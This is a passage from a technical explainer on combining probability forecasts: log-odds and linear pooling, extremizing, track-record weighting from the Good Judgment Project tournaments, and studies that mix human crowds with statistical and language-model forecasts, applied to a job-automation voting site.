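| 39% and 66% | 52.5% | 52.5% | 52.7% |
| 2% and 50% | 26% | 26% | 12.5% |
| 2%, 40% and 50% | 30.7% | 40% | 19.3% |

The choice of pooling rule makes little difference for the accountant figures, because log-odds rise almost linearly between about 30% and 70%. They change much faster near 0% and 100%. Going from 2% to 1% changes the log-odds about as much as going from 50% to 33%, so the log-odds pool is closer to the more confident forecast than an average of the probabilities would be.

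Pooling in log-odds gives more weight to the more confident forecast, which makes sense if that forecaster is well calibrated. A well-calibrated person who says 2% must have strong evidence, while one who says 50% may know nothing about the question. For these two forecasts, the log-odds pool gives 12.5% and the linear pool gives 26%. The log-odds pool has the better expected Brier score if the true chance is below 19.25%, the midpoint between the two results, and the linear pool is better above that.

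In *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (2014), Ville Satopää, Robin Pemantle and Lyle Ungar compared pooling rules on forecasts of 123 world events. The forecasts came from 44 "superforecasters" selected for their accuracy by the Good Judgment Project, a team in a US government forecasting tournament. The linear pool had a Brier score of 0.132 and the log-odds pool 0.128. Forecasting the base rate for every event would have scored 0.152.

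The log-odds pool would work badly on the website's votes, because the site apparently counts "No chance" as 0% and "Highly likely" as 100%. A single 0% makes the pool 0%, a single 100% makes it 100%, and the formula is undefined if both occur. Satopää and colleagues avoided this by replacing 0 and 1 with 0.001 and 0.999, but the choice of limits can change the result. The ten votes in the earlier example were one "No chance", two "Low", one "Uncertain", two "Moderate" and four "Highly likely". Their mean is 65% and their median is 75%, while their log-odds pool is 80% with limits of 1% and 99%, and 89% with limits of 0.1% and 99.9%.

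### Why an average of good forecasts is too timid

In 2010, Roopesh Ranjan and Tilmann Gneiting proved that a linear pool of calibrated forecasts is not calibrated unless the forecasts always agree. The pooled forecast stays too close to the base rate.

A puzzle from Satopää and colleagues shows how this happens. Someone draws a coin at random from a basket holding one fair coin and one two-headed coin. Two forecasters each see a separate flip of that coin and estimate the chance that it is two-headed. A forecaster who sees heads should say 2/3, and one who sees tails should say 0.

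Averaging the two forecasters' perfectly calibrated forecasts gives a miscalibrated one. When both see heads, the average is 2/3, but the true chance is 4/5. When one sees heads and the other tails, the average is 1/3, even though the coin is certainly fair.

The general proof needs only a little algebra. As in the last section, let *g* and *f* be the forecasts from the model and the poll, *w* the weight on the poll, and *y* the outcome. The pool is *P* = *wf* + (1 − *w*)*g*. If both sources are calibrated, then *E*[*yf*] = *E*[*f*²] and *E*[*yg*] = *E*[*g*²], which gives

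$$E[P(y-P)]=w(1-w)\,E[(f-g)^2]$$

The left side would be zero for a calibrated pool, but the right side is positive whenever both sources get some weight and sometimes disagree. Since *y* − *P* averages zero over all questions, a positive value means that events tend to happen more often than the pool implies when *P* is high, and less often when *P* is low.

With equal weights, the right side equals a quarter of the mean squared gap between the sources, which is the average's guaranteed gain from the last section. So when the sources are calibrated, the more the average gains from their disagreement, the more underconfident it is.

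The theorem applies only to calibrated sources. *Combining Predictive Distributions* (Gneiting and Ranjan, 2011) extended it to forecasts of quantities and showed that linear pooling tends to widen the range of outcomes, which is useful when the sources are overconfident. If one forecaster is nearly sure there will be 1.28 to 1.32 million accountants in 2030, and another is nearly sure of 1.38 to 1.42 million, the linear pool covers both ranges and may be more realistic than either forecast.

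Ranjan and Gneiting's own remedy was the beta-transformed linear pool, which passes the linear pool through a curve with two parameters. The curve leaves the pool unchanged when both parameters equal 1 and moves 60% to about 73% when both equal 5. According to *Forecast combinations*, analysts can estimate the parameters and the weights together from past outcomes, even if the sources are not calibrated. The website cannot use this method yet because it has no past outcomes.

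### Adding up separate evidence

Extremizing is a simpler correction. It multiplies the pooled log-odds by a factor *a* greater than 1:

$$L_{\text{new}}=a\times L$$

With *a* = 2, a pooled forecast of 60%, or odds of 1.5 to 1, becomes odds of 2.25 to 1, or 69%.

The coin puzzle shows why making the pooled forecast more extreme can be right. Each flip of heads doubles the odds that the coin is two-headed, so two separate flips raise them from 1:1 to 4:1, a probability of 4/5. Averaging the two forecasts' log-odds gives odds of only 2:1, as if there had been one flip. The right factor for multiplying the averaged log-odds is therefore 2, the number of separate pieces of evidence.

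If both forecasters had watched the same flip, the right answer would be 2/3 and the right factor 1. Their forecasts would be the same in either case, so nobody could tell from those alone which answer was right. Someone who was completely unsure could choose 73%, halfway between 67% and 80%. That would add 0.004 to the expected Brier score in either case, compared with 0.018 for choosing the wrong answer.

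Most real groups share some of their evidence. Satopää and colleagues modelled *N* forecasters who each have the same amount of information, with any two sharing a proportion λ of it. A central quantity in their solution is

$$\gamma=\frac{N}{1+(N-1)\lambda}$$

This works like a count of separate forecasters. It is also roughly the best extremizing factor when the base rate is 50% and each person knows only a small part of what will decide the outcome. If people know more, the best factor is larger.

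| Share of information in common (λ) | γ for 2 forecasters | γ for 7,029 forecasters |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.00 | 7,029 |
| 10% | 1.82 | 10.0 |
| 50% | 1.33 | 2.0 |
| 90% | 1.05 | 1.1 |
| 100% | 1.00 | 1.0 |

Satopää and colleagues estimated the overlap in forecasters' information from the forecasts, since people with the same information tend to give similar answers. On the superforecasters' 123 events, their method scored 0.123, better than either the linear or the log-odds pool.

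Teams of superforecasters often need little or no extremizing. Team members know a lot and share it, so each person's forecast already includes most of what the group knows. Extremizing helps more when people work separately, and it improved the Good Judgment Project's forecasts from ordinary participants.

### More extreme than what?

Multiplying the log-odds by *a* moves every forecast away from 50%. *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* (Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and colleagues, 2017) argues that forecasts should move away from the base rate instead. If it rains on 10% of days in Phoenix, a 40% forecast of rain is more extreme than a 30% one, even though it is closer to 50%.

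Each calibrated forecaster has already taken the base rate into account. Adding up two forecasts therefore counts it twice, and the pool has to subtract it once. Writing *L*₀ for the log-odds of the base rate, extremizing becomes

$$L_{\text{new}}=L_0+a\,(L-L_0)$$

Extremizing away from the base rate instead of 50% can reverse the direction of the adjustment. In the last section's accountant example, the fitted formula gives 17% and the poll 66%, and their log-odds pool is 38.7%. With a factor of 1.5, extremizing away from 50% lowers the pool to 33.4%, while extremizing away from an assumed base rate of 15% raises it to 54.4%.

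Lichtendahl and colleagues also show that the best pool can be less extreme than the average, and they call this adjustment anti-extremizing. In a version of their loan example, two experts predict whether the next borrower will default. Each started with no idea of the default rate and has seen two past borrowers, so each forecasts (defaults + 1)/(borrowers + 2). One saw two defaults and forecasts 75%. The other saw one default and one repayment and forecasts 50%, so their average is 62.5%.

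If the experts saw four different borrowers, then three of the four defaulted and the best forecast is 4/6, or 66.7%. If they had one borrower in common, that borrower must have defaulted, because the first expert saw only defaults. Together they saw three borrowers, two of whom defaulted, so the best forecast is 3/5, or 60%, which is below the average of their forecasts and closer to the base rate of 50%.

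To test their approach, Lichtendahl and colleagues combined three machine-learning models' predictions of which home loans would default and which used cars were defective. The base rates were 8.5% and 12.3%, far from 50%. Their pools, which include the base rate, were more accurate than existing methods. But they could estimate the weights from about a million loans and 73,000 cars with known outcomes.

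### Choosing a factor without past results

In *Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?* (2021), Eric Neyman and Tim Roughgarden ask how much extremizing is safe when nobody knows how the forecasters' evidence overlaps. They compare each pooling rule with an ideal forecaster who has all the forecasters' evidence and knows how it fits together. The ideal forecaster has a lower squared error than the base rate, and they measure what share of that improvement each rule is guaranteed to achieve.

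For two experts, picking one at random guarantees 50% of the improvement, and a simple average guarantees 70.6%. If the base rate is known, moving the average 1.292 times as far from the base rate guarantees 76.0%, and no other rule can guarantee more. The recommended factor grows with the number of experts but never exceeds about 1.73. It applies to probabilities, not log-odds. In the accountant example, a factor of 1.292 would raise the average from 41.5% to 15 + 1.292 × 26.5, or 49.2%.

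The factor is modest because it has to work for both separate and shared evidence. In one of Neyman and Roughgarden's examples, the best factor for two experts is 2 if their evidence is separate and 1 if it is identical. A factor of 4/3 achieves 89% of the possible improvement in both cases.

These guarantees rest on two assumptions. First, a new piece of evidence must be worth less to someone who already knows more. This fails if two people each see one of two coins and have to predict whether the coins match. Both will say 50%, and no pooling rule can recover the answer they could work out together. Second, each expert must make the best possible forecast from the evidence they have, which makes their forecasts calibrated. Nobody has shown that the website's visitors or its model do this.

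### Why extremizing the accountant pool would be a mistake

Visitors to the accountant page have probably read many of the same stories about AI and layoffs, and they can see the site's score before they vote. If they share 90% of their evidence, the 7,029 votes carry about as much information as 1.1 independent forecasters, so their agreement is almost no reason to make the pooled forecast more extreme.

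Nobody has measured how much evidence voters share, so the error could be large. Assuming that they share only 10% would mean multiplying the log-odds by about 10, which would turn a poll of 66% into 99.9%.

Neyman's *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) gives a medical example of the same mistake. A disease affects 0.1% of people, and a positive test multiplies the odds of having it by ten, which raises the probability to about 1%. A second positive test would raise it to about 9% if the tests were independent. But if the second test is wrong whenever the first is, it adds nothing and the probability stays at about 1%. Likewise, a second reader of the same layoff story adds no new evidence.

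The model's evidence is not fully separate from the voters' either, because the operator who chose its training labels probably formed a view of AI from much the same news. A pool of several exposure scores would have the same problem. Lichtendahl and colleagues point out that models trained on the same data often pick up the same features.

Miscalibration is a more serious objection to extremizing. Suppose the true chance in the accountant example is 25%. The simple average of 41.5% is 16.5 points too high, and Neyman and Roughgarden's factor would increase the error to 24.2 points. A site that suspects its voters exaggerate should correct for that before it considers extremizing.

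Critics object to routine extremizing even for good forecasters. *Principled extremizing of aggregated forecasts*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that extremizing gives the analyst one more number to choose, the extremizing factor. A factor that worked well on past geopolitical questions might suit only those forecasters and those questions. Satopää and colleagues also warn that choosing the factor by trial and error on past data can overfit. Their theory gives some support to mild extremizing, since a small push away from 50% is more likely to help than to hurt. But it assumes calibrated forecasters and a base rate of 50%.

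Extremizing would be easier to defend if the site asked practising accountants for a probability before showing them any score, and if their past forecasts had been well calibrated. They would know things about clients and regulators that a formula fitted to employment data could not include. Suppose the accountants and the formula both said 25%, against a base rate of 15%. If their evidence were wholly separate, a pooled forecast of 38.6% would be justified. Multiplying the shift in log-odds from the base rate by 1.3 instead of 2, to allow for a good deal of overlap, would give 28.7%.

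## Weighting forecasters by track record in the geopolitical tournaments

The votes on Will Robots Take My Job? can't be used to identify which visitors are good forecasters, because none has resolved. The best evidence on how a site could use resolved forecasts comes from four years of tournaments in which researchers scored thousands of volunteers' forecasts of world events.

### Who took part and how they scored

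From 2011 to 2015, the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), the research arm of the US intelligence agencies, ran a programme called Aggregative Contingent Estimation (ACE). It funded five university teams to collect and combine probabilities from crowds, and compared the teams on the same questions. The Good Judgment Project, led by Barbara Mellers and Philip Tetlock, won by a wide margin every year. The project studied over a million forecasts of more than 500 events (Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues, 2019, *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments*).

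The project's volunteers chose to take part, as the website's voters do, but joining took far more effort than voting on the website. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) describes the first two years. Entrants needed a bachelor's degree and spent about two hours on psychological and political tests. Of those who qualified, 83% were men and almost two-thirds had some postgraduate training. The first year began with 2,246 people.

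Each question had a deadline and a clear outcome. One was whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office as Italy's prime minister before 1 January 2012. Questions stayed open for 102 days on average, and forecasters could change their answers at any time.

ACE used the doubled version of the Brier score, which runs from 0 to 2, so someone who always says 50% scores 0.5. Mellers and Tetlock's team averaged each person's score over days and questions, so forecasters did better if they reached the right answer early. Volunteers who answered enough questions received $150 or $250 a year regardless of accuracy, and leaderboards listed the best forecasters.

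### Training, teams and the top 2%

The researchers randomly assigned some people in the tournament to a 45-minute course in probabilistic reasoning, which taught them to look up how often similar events had happened and to average estimates from several sources. They also randomly assigned people to work alone or in online teams. After the first year they took the 60 most accurate forecasters, about the top 2%, called them superforecasters and put them in five teams of 12.

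These are the average individual scores in the second year, by when people made their forecasts:

| Group | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, no training | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.26 |
| Alone, with training | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Team, no training | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| Team, with training | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Superforecaster teams | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.07 |

Training improved the scores of people working alone by 0.02 to 0.04, and teamwork improved those of untrained people by 0.07 to 0.10. People were assigned to these conditions at random, so training and teamwork probably caused most of the gains. Superforecasters scored 0.09 to 0.15 better than trained teams, but that gap does not measure the effect of selection alone, because superforecasters also worked with other strong forecasters and had a title to live up to. They also put in much more effort,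 making 7.8 forecasts per question, while members of regular teams made 1.6.

### Skill or luck?

Good forecasters can do badly on a single question. One tournament question asked whether government forces would be involved in a deadly clash in the South or East China Sea by the end of 2011. The best forecasters started at about 20%, the base rate, and sensibly lowered their estimates as the deadline approached. On 11 December, a Chinese fisherman killed a South Korean coast guard officer. The trained teams scored 1.44 on the question, worse than untrained people working alone, who scored 1.31.

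Luck matters less over a whole year, but the forecasters at the top of a ranking have usually been both skilled and lucky. If accuracy in one period correlates at *r* with accuracy in the next, people who scored *z* standard deviations better than average should score only about *rz* standard deviations better next time. The top 2% of a normal distribution average about 2.4 standard deviations above the mean, so with a correlation of 0.4 their lead should shrink to about one standard deviation.

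The superforecasters' lead did not shrink in the second year, and Mellers et al. (2015), in *Identifying and cultivating superforecasters as a method of improving probabilistic predictions*, report that they defied the expectation of a decline two years in a row. But working in elite teams may have made them better forecasters, which would have hidden some of that decline. The result therefore shows that superforecasters stayed accurate under those conditions, but not that luck played no part in their selection.

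*Forecasting forecaster accuracy* (Himmelstein, Atanasov and Budescu, 2021) provides a cleaner test, because nobody in the study joined an elite team. It used IARPA's next tournament, which also tried to combine human and machine forecasts. In 2018, 326 active volunteers forecast 188 questions. Their accuracy on the first 94 questions to resolve correlated with their accuracy on the other 94 at 0.36 to 0.40, depending on the accuracy measure. In 2019, with 547 paid online workers and 398 questions, the correlations were 0.54 and 0.60 on two of the measures. Skill therefore persists, but a short record is a noisy measure of it.

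### The pooling algorithm, step by step

The Good Judgment Project used what it knew about each forecaster to combine their forecasts. Dana, Atanasov and colleagues (2019), in *Are markets more accurate than polls?*, describe one version of its algorithm, and Martin (2026), in *Improving Geopolitical Forecasts with Bayesian Networks*, writes out the formulas for a gentler one. Both follow the same steps:

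1. Drop old forecasts. Dana and colleagues keep the latest 20% of the forecasts on a question, and Martin keeps 72%.
2. Score each person's past accuracy. Martin compares a person's Brier score on each resolved question with other people's scores on it, which stops someone from looking skilled by choosing easy questions. The average result, rescaled so that the worst forecaster gets 0.1 and the best gets 1, is the accuracy score *c*.
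3. Score how often each person updates. Martin counts the forecasts a person has made on the current question and rescales the count in the same way to get *f*.
4. Multiply the two scores to get each person's weight, and take a weighted average of the probabilities:

$$w_i=c_i^{\gamma}\times f_i^{\delta},\qquad \bar p=\frac{\sum_i w_i\,p_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

5. Extremize the average, because forecasters hold different pieces of evidence:

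$$\hat p=\frac{\bar p^{\,a}}{\bar p^{\,a}+(1-\bar p)^{a}}$$

The last formula multiplies the log-odds by *a*. The exponents γ and δ control how strongly the weights favour the best forecasters. Martin sets both to 1 and *a* to 1.5. Dana and colleagues raise the accuracy score to the power of 4 and set *a* to 2. With a power of 4, someone halfway between the worst and best forecasters gets 9% of the best forecaster's weight, and the worst gets a ten-thousandth of it.

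Forecasters who update often get more weight because frequent updating is a sign of skill. In *Small steps to accuracy*, Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues (2020) used over 400,000 forecasts from the four years of the tournament and found that people who change their forecasts in small steps are more accurate. Unlike past accuracy, updating can be observed before any question resolves.

Suppose Ana, Ben and Carla forecast whether the official count of accountants will fall by at least 10% by 2030. Ana said 35% last year and now says 20%, so the algorithm drops her old forecast. All three forecasters' accuracy and update scores come from a larger crowd.

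| | Latest forecast | Accuracy score | Update score | Weight | Share of total weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 20% | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.72 | 59% |
| Ben | 30% | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.30 | 25% |
| Carla | 60% | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.20 | 16% |

The simple mean of the latest forecasts is 36.7%. The weighted average is 29.0%, and extremizing with *a* = 1.5 lowers it to 20.7%. Using Dana and colleagues' settings and leaving out the update scores gives a weighted average of 24.5% and a final forecast of 9.5%, less than half the lowest individual forecast. Settings that suit hundreds of people can produce forecasts that are too extreme when there are only three.

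The formula also pushes forecasts away from 50%. That probably suited the tournament, where events often turned out to be less likely than people thought. Early in a question's run, events that the project's prediction market priced at 41% to 50% happened only about a quarter of the time. For accountants, 29.0% is above the 15% base rate assumed earlier, so extremizing away from that base rate instead, with the same factor, would raise the forecast to 38.4%.

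The project's researchers also averaged log-odds instead of probabilities. Satopää, Baron and colleagues (2014) derived such a formula in *Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model* and applied it to forecasts from over 1,300 experts. The formula is hard to overfit because it has only one number to estimate. In the example, a log-odds pool with the same weights gives 27.7% before extremizing and 19.2% after, so the choice between averaging log-odds and averaging probabilities matters much less than the weights do.

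### How much each step gained

Dana and colleagues measured the gain from each step on one set of forecasts. These came from 535 volunteers whom the project had randomly assigned to a prediction market, where people trade shares that pay out if an event happens, so the price works as a forecast. The volunteers also had to state their own probability before each trade. The researchers pooled these probabilities for 113 questions, using settings they had chosen based on other forecasters' data from an earlier year.

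The right-hand column converts each score into the probability that a forecaster would have to give the correct answer every time to get it.

| Method | Brier score (0 to 2) | Equivalent probability on the correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Simple mean of all stated probabilities | 0.283 | 62.4% |
| Keep only the latest 20% | 0.249 | 64.7% |
| Add weights for the forecaster's record | 0.217 | 67.1% |
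| Add extremizing | 0.210 | 67.6% |
| Market price | 0.227 | 66.3% |
| Mean of the full algorithm and the market price | 0.210 | 67.6% |

The algorithm cut the simple mean's score by 26%. Dropping old forecasts produced 47% of that gain, weighting 44% and extremizing 10%. These shares depend partly on the order of the steps, since extremizing a stale, unweighted average might have helped by a different amount. The weights may have reflected updating as well as accuracy, so accuracy alone may not explain the gain from weighting.

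Dropping old forecasts doesn't require track records, so the website could do it now. The latest 20% of the accountant poll would be about 1,400 votes. The right cut-off for a 20-year question is unknown, but it should at least exclude votes from before ChatGPT's release.

The full algorithm's lead over the market could easily have been chance (p = 0.15). *Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds* (2017) reports a larger test that randomly assigned more than 2,400 people to markets or to polls that asked for probabilities and scored their accuracy. Over two seasons and 261 events, market prices were more accurate than the simple mean of the polls. Team polls beat the market once the researchers gave more weight to recent forecasts and accurate forecasters and recalibrated the result. In Scientific American's *The Best Bet in Crowd Prediction*, Pavel Atanasov, who worked on the project, puts the improvement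 at 10% to 20%.

The polls did best against the market early in long questions. In Dana and colleagues' data, where lower scores are better, the algorithm scored 0.232 and the market 0.271 in the first half of a question. In the second half the market was slightly better, with 0.185 against the algorithm's 0.191. Traders may not want to tie up money for months, which would be an even bigger problem for a question about jobs in 2030.

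Accounts of the project often cite two larger figures. Mellers and colleagues (2019) report that the algorithm beat the simple mean of a control group by as much as 60%. That figure probably includes the effects of training, teamwork and selection, since it compares different groups of people. They also report that lay forecasters were 30% more accurate than intelligence analysts who had classified information. The wiki page *Good Judgment Project* attributes part of this gap to the pooling method, because the analysts' forecasts came from an internal prediction market that apparently had little trading.

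### A 2026 reanalysis of all four years

Martin tested whether machine learning could improve on the weighted pool. He used 694,442 forecasts by 9,480 people on 303 yes-or-no questions, and took the pool's settings from earlier research instead of tuning them. The pool had an AUC of 0.985 out of 1, on the same ranking measure Frey and Osborne used for their classifier. Bayesian networks, which model how variables depend on one another, reached 0.940 at best, and logistic regression reached 0.839.

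The pool's win over the other models is less impressive because each model started from one person's forecast and its distance from the pool, without any information on whether the pool was higher or lower. If a person said 40% and the distance was 20 points, the pool could have been at 20% or 60%. Martin also did not report the AUC of an unweighted pool, so his results cannot show how much the weights helped. They also cannot show whether extremizing helped, because it keeps forecasts in the same order and AUC depends only on the order.

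Adding past accuracy to these models did not improve them, but this is not good evidence against using track records. We can use a person's record to judge how far to trust their forecast, not whether the event will happen. A logistic regression without interactions cannot give an accurate person's forecast more weight. It can only use their record to raise or lower the probability, regardless of what they forecast. The Bayesian networks could have given accurate people's forecasts more weight, but Martin had to reduce past accuracy to two levels.

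### How many resolved questions are enough?

Atanasov writes in Scientific American that a record of about 20 questions was enough to start giving better forecasters more weight. Himmelstein and colleagues' findings are consistent with 20 as a minimum. The researchers predicted people's later accuracy from their forecasting records and from tests of intelligence, thinking style and political knowledge. Once 20 questions had resolved, the records were more useful than the tests. But until 40 had resolved, the most useful part of a record was the number of forecasts a person had made, rather than their accuracy. Adding the records clearly improved the statistical model only after about 60 questions had resolved.

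A standard formula from psychological testing, the Spearman–Brown formula, shows how slowly a noisy record improves. If two records of the same length have a correlation of *r*, two records *k* times as long should have a correlation of

$$r_k=\frac{k\,r}{1+(k-1)\,r}$$

If the correlation is 0.4, doubling the length of the record raises it to 0.57, and raising it to 0.8 takes a record six times as long. Until records are that long, a site should shrink each person's score toward the average. With a correlation of 0.4, it should treat someone who has scored one standard deviation better than average as about 0.4 standard deviations better.

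How a site measures accuracy also matters, because a plain average would reward people who wait until the answer is nearly known. In the tournament's second year, untrained people working alone scored 0.26 in a question's last week, almost the same as superforecasters in its first week (0.25). Himmelstein and colleagues adjusted for timing and used item response theory, a method from exam design that accounts for how hard each question is and how sharply it separates good forecasters from bad ones. After 80 questions, a model using this measure explained 57% of the differences in people's later accuracy, compared with 34% for a model using a simpler measure.

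The choice of measure made less difference to the pooled forecast. Himmelstein and colleagues estimated their weights from 124 questions and tested them on the next 64:

| Weights | Brier score (0 to 2) |
|---|---|
| None | 0.271 |
| Tests only | 0.239 |
| Simple past accuracy | 0.251 |
| Past accuracy, adjusted for difficulty and timing | 0.238 to 0.240 |
| Tests and past accuracy together | 0.236 to 0.242 |

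The best weights cut the score by 13%, as did Dana and colleagues' weighting step. Himmelstein and colleagues conclude that most of the benefit comes from having some way to tell skilled people from unskilled ones. The tests did about as well as past accuracy, so they would help a site whose users have no record yet. But the researchers still needed resolved questions to work out how much each test should count.

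These comparisons may overstate the benefit of weighting, because the baseline gave everyone equal weight. A median of recent forecasts is harder to beat, because it already limits the influence of people with extreme answers, who often have poor records. Ana, Ben and Carla's median is 30%, almost the same as their weighted average of 29%. A site that already uses a recency-weighted median, as Metaculus does, should therefore expect less than a 13% improvement from adding track records. Adding them may still be worthwhile, because weights can favour an accurate minority when the median is wrong.

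Weighting also suits a large group of individual forecasters better than the website's two sources, a model and a poll. A mistake in one person's weight hardly changes the combined forecast of hundreds of people, but any mistake in weighting two sources directly affects the result.

### Weighting people by what they add

Accuracy weights can give a lot of weight to several people who all make the same mistakes. David Budescu and Eva Chen proposed scoring people by their contribution to the crowd instead. To find a person's contribution, remove their forecasts, pool everyone else's, and see how much worse the crowd's score becomes. With *P* as the crowd's forecast and *P*₋ⱼ as its forecast without person *j*, the contribution over *N* resolved questions is

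$$C_j=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{q=1}^{N}\left[(P_{-j,q}-o_q)^2-(P_q-o_q)^2\right]$$

Their method drops people whose contribution is negative and weights the others by the size of theirs.

Suppose the number of accountants does not fall by 10%. The simple mean of Ana, Ben and Carla's forecasts, 36.7%, scores 0.134 on the 0-to-1 scale. Without Carla, the mean would be 25% and score 0.063, so her contribution is −0.072. Without Ana, it would be 45% and score 0.203, so her contribution is +0.068. Ben's is +0.026.

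A little algebra shows what contribution rewards over many questions. Let *e* be the error of the rest of the crowd and *d* the person's own error. In an equal-weight crowd of *n* people, the contribution is

$$C_j=\frac{(2n-1)\,E[e^2]-2(n-1)\,E[ed]-E[d^2]}{n^2}$$

In a large crowd, the person's own squared error, *E*[*d*²], has very little effect. The main term is *E*[*ed*], which is large when the person makes big mistakes on the same questions as everyone else.

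If nine people have a pooled Brier score of 0.20, a tenth who always copies their pooled forecast has the same score but adds nothing. Suppose the tenth person instead has a worse score, 0.24, but tends to be wrong on different questions, so that *E*[*ed*], the average product of their error and the pool's, is 0.16. Adding this person improves the pool's score from 0.200 to 0.193. An accountant with an unusual view of the profession could likewise improve a pool of technology enthusiasts, even if the accountant were less accurate than they are.

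But luck affects contribution at least as much as it affects accuracy. On a yes-or-no question, everyone whose forecast is closer to the outcome than the rest of the crowd's gets a positive contribution, including those who guessed. Contribution also depends on who else takes part, so a site would have to recalculate it as people join and leave. Dropping people with clearly negative records is safer than trusting small differences between positive ones.

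### Keeping only the best few

Albert Mannes, Jack Soll and Richard Larrick suggested a simpler method, the select crowd. It ranks people by past accuracy, keeps the best few, often five, and averages their forecasts equally. Because this needs only a rough ranking, small errors in measuring people's skill do less harm than they would if the method used precise weights. Dana and colleagues' power of 4 has a similar effect because it leaves most people with very little weight.

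Whether a small group beats the whole crowd depends on how much of the forecasters' error is shared and how much is independent. Suppose 50 people forecast the chance that accounting jobs will shrink, and all share an error of 10 points because nobody knows how fast AI will improve. The best five also have independent errors of 15 points, and the other 45 have independent errors of 25 points. Averaging the best five would give an error of √(10² + 15²/5), or 12.0 points. Averaging all 50 would give a smaller error, 10.6 points, because it cancels most of their independent errors.

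The result changes if the other 45 also share a bias. If they all lean 20 points too high, the whole crowd's error rises to 20.9 points, while the error of the best five stays at 12.0. In this example, the best five are more accurate once the others' shared bias exceeds about 6 points. Select crowds are therefore more attractive for a website poll, where the same news stories may mislead thousands of voters, than for a panel of careful forecasters.

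Nebbione, Doran and colleagues (2018), in *Deep Neural Ranking for Crowdsourced Geopolitical Event Forecasting*, used first-year data from the Good Judgment Project to test a more elaborate way of choosing a select crowd. They trained a neural network to predict which of two people's forecasts was closer to the truth, using their records, their confidence and the question's topic. Pooling the forecasts of the top-ranked people beat a standard weighted average. However, a programming error put some of the test questions in the network's training data. Nebbione and colleagues say this did not affect the crowd results, but the same network chose the crowd, so the evidence is weak.

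A site that found its best forecasters would also need to let them give precise answers. When researchers rounded the project's forecasts to seven equal categories, the average Brier score got 10.4% worse for superforecasters but only 0.5% worse for untrained people working alone (Mellers and colleagues, 2019). The website's five labels may therefore lose little information from its typical visitor but much more from the few whose votes would deserve the most weight.

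## Mixing human forecasts with model forecasts

Good Judgment's algorithm weighted forecasts from hundreds of people, but Will Robots Take My Job? has only two sources, a model and a crowd. Several experiments have combined model and crowd forecasts and scored the results. The largest came from IARPA, the agency that sponsored the tournaments the Good Judgment Project won.

### People and machines in the Hybrid Forecasting Competition

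IARPA's page *Hybrid Forecasting Competition* describes a research programme that ran for nearly three years and ended in May 2020. One of the two main contractors, a University of Southern California institute, built a system called SAGE. *Hybrid forecasting of geopolitical events* (Benjamin, Morstatter and colleagues, 2023) reports on SAGE's final trial, in which 1,085 people forecast 398 questions over eight months of 2019.

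IARPA's testers ran a control group of 538 people on a separate website with no charts or machine forecasts. The SAGE team randomly assigned the other 547 people to three versions of its own site:

- The first version showed news articles and charts of past data.
- The second added a forecast from ARIMA, a standard statistical method that projects the patterns in a data series forward.
- The third also let people change the model's settings and adjust its forecast.

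The charts and ARIMA forecasts covered only 177 of the 398 questions. The table gives scores standardized for each question's difficulty, so zero is average and lower is better.

| Version | Median score | Score at the best quarter's cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| Control, no data or machine | −0.259 | −0.486 |
| Data | −0.156 | −0.472 |
| Data and machine forecast | −0.198 | −0.537 |
| Interactive machine forecast | −0.196 | −0.508 |

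Among SAGE users, those who saw machine forecasts did somewhat better than those who saw only data. But the control group had the best median score, and only skilled forecasters with access to machine forecasts beat their counterparts in the control group. People rarely used the interactive features.

The team also pooled machine forecasts directly with human ones. It combined the human forecasts much as the Good Judgment Project had, giving extra weight to recent forecasts and to people with good records. At first it gave the machine a fixed fraction of the crowd's weight, such as a quarter. The best-scoring pool instead gave the machine the weight of eight people of average skill on questions with a data series, and of four on other questions. The team chose its starting weights by testing them on past forecasts.

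If *n* people of average skill have answered a question that has a data series, the model forecast gets 8/(8 + *n*) of the weight, or 80% with two people, half with eight and 7% with a hundred.

SAGE's best pool scored 0.3065 on the 0-to-2 Brier scale, and the control group's best pool scored 0.3398. That is an improvement of about 10%, the figure IARPA cites for the programme. Benjamin and colleagues then reran the pooling in stages to see where the improvement came from:

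| Pool | Gain over the control group's best pool | Share of the full gain |
|---|---|---|
| Control group's forecasts, SAGE's pooling algorithm | 0.010 | 31% |
| Add SAGE users' forecasts | 0.032 | 97% |
| Add machine forecasts | 0.033 | 100% |

Adding the machine forecasts to the pool therefore produced only about 3% of the gain. The middle step doubled the number of people, which could have improved the pool by itself. But many of the added people had seen machine forecasts, so those forecasts may have contributed to the gain from that step too.

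In a cleaner comparison, limited to the questions the team's strongest model covered, pooled forecasts from people who could see a model's forecast scored 6% better than those from people who could not. Adding the model's forecast to the pool improved scores by another 2% to 3%. None of these effects was statistically significant on its own.

These gains are small given how complementary the two sources seemed. The best model was more accurate than the average of the human forecasts and only slightly less accurate than the best human-only pool. Across questions, the model's scores correlated with that pool's at just 0.3, so the two often did badly on different questions. A few very bad model forecasts, mostly due to faulty data, lowered the model's average accuracy. The team also used a classifier to predict when the model would beat the human pool, but near the end of the trial it reached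 an AUC of 0.60, only a little better than guessing.

Model forecasts helped more when there were fewer human forecasters. When the forecasts of randomly chosen users were deleted, pools that included a model lost less accuracy than pools without one. This matters for occupations with few votes on the website, such as loan interviewers, which had seven. SAGE's rule would give the model 53% of the weight there. For accountants, which had 7,029 votes, it would give the model 0.1%, which is far too little if the voters share the same errors.

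### Learning the weight from outcomes

The SAGE team began with weights based on older data. Tiwari and colleagues instead estimated the weights from each new batch of outcomes. They used 4,974 resolved yes-or-no questions that already had a forecast from a prediction market, a forecasting crowd or a set of statistical methods. Four openly available language models then forecast the same questions without searching the web.

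The best language model had a Brier score of 0.0946 on the 0-to-1 scale, which was 24.94% worse than the existing forecasts' 0.0757. Even so, a pool with learned weights scored 0.0732. This was 3.35% better than the existing forecasts, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.8% to 4.9%.

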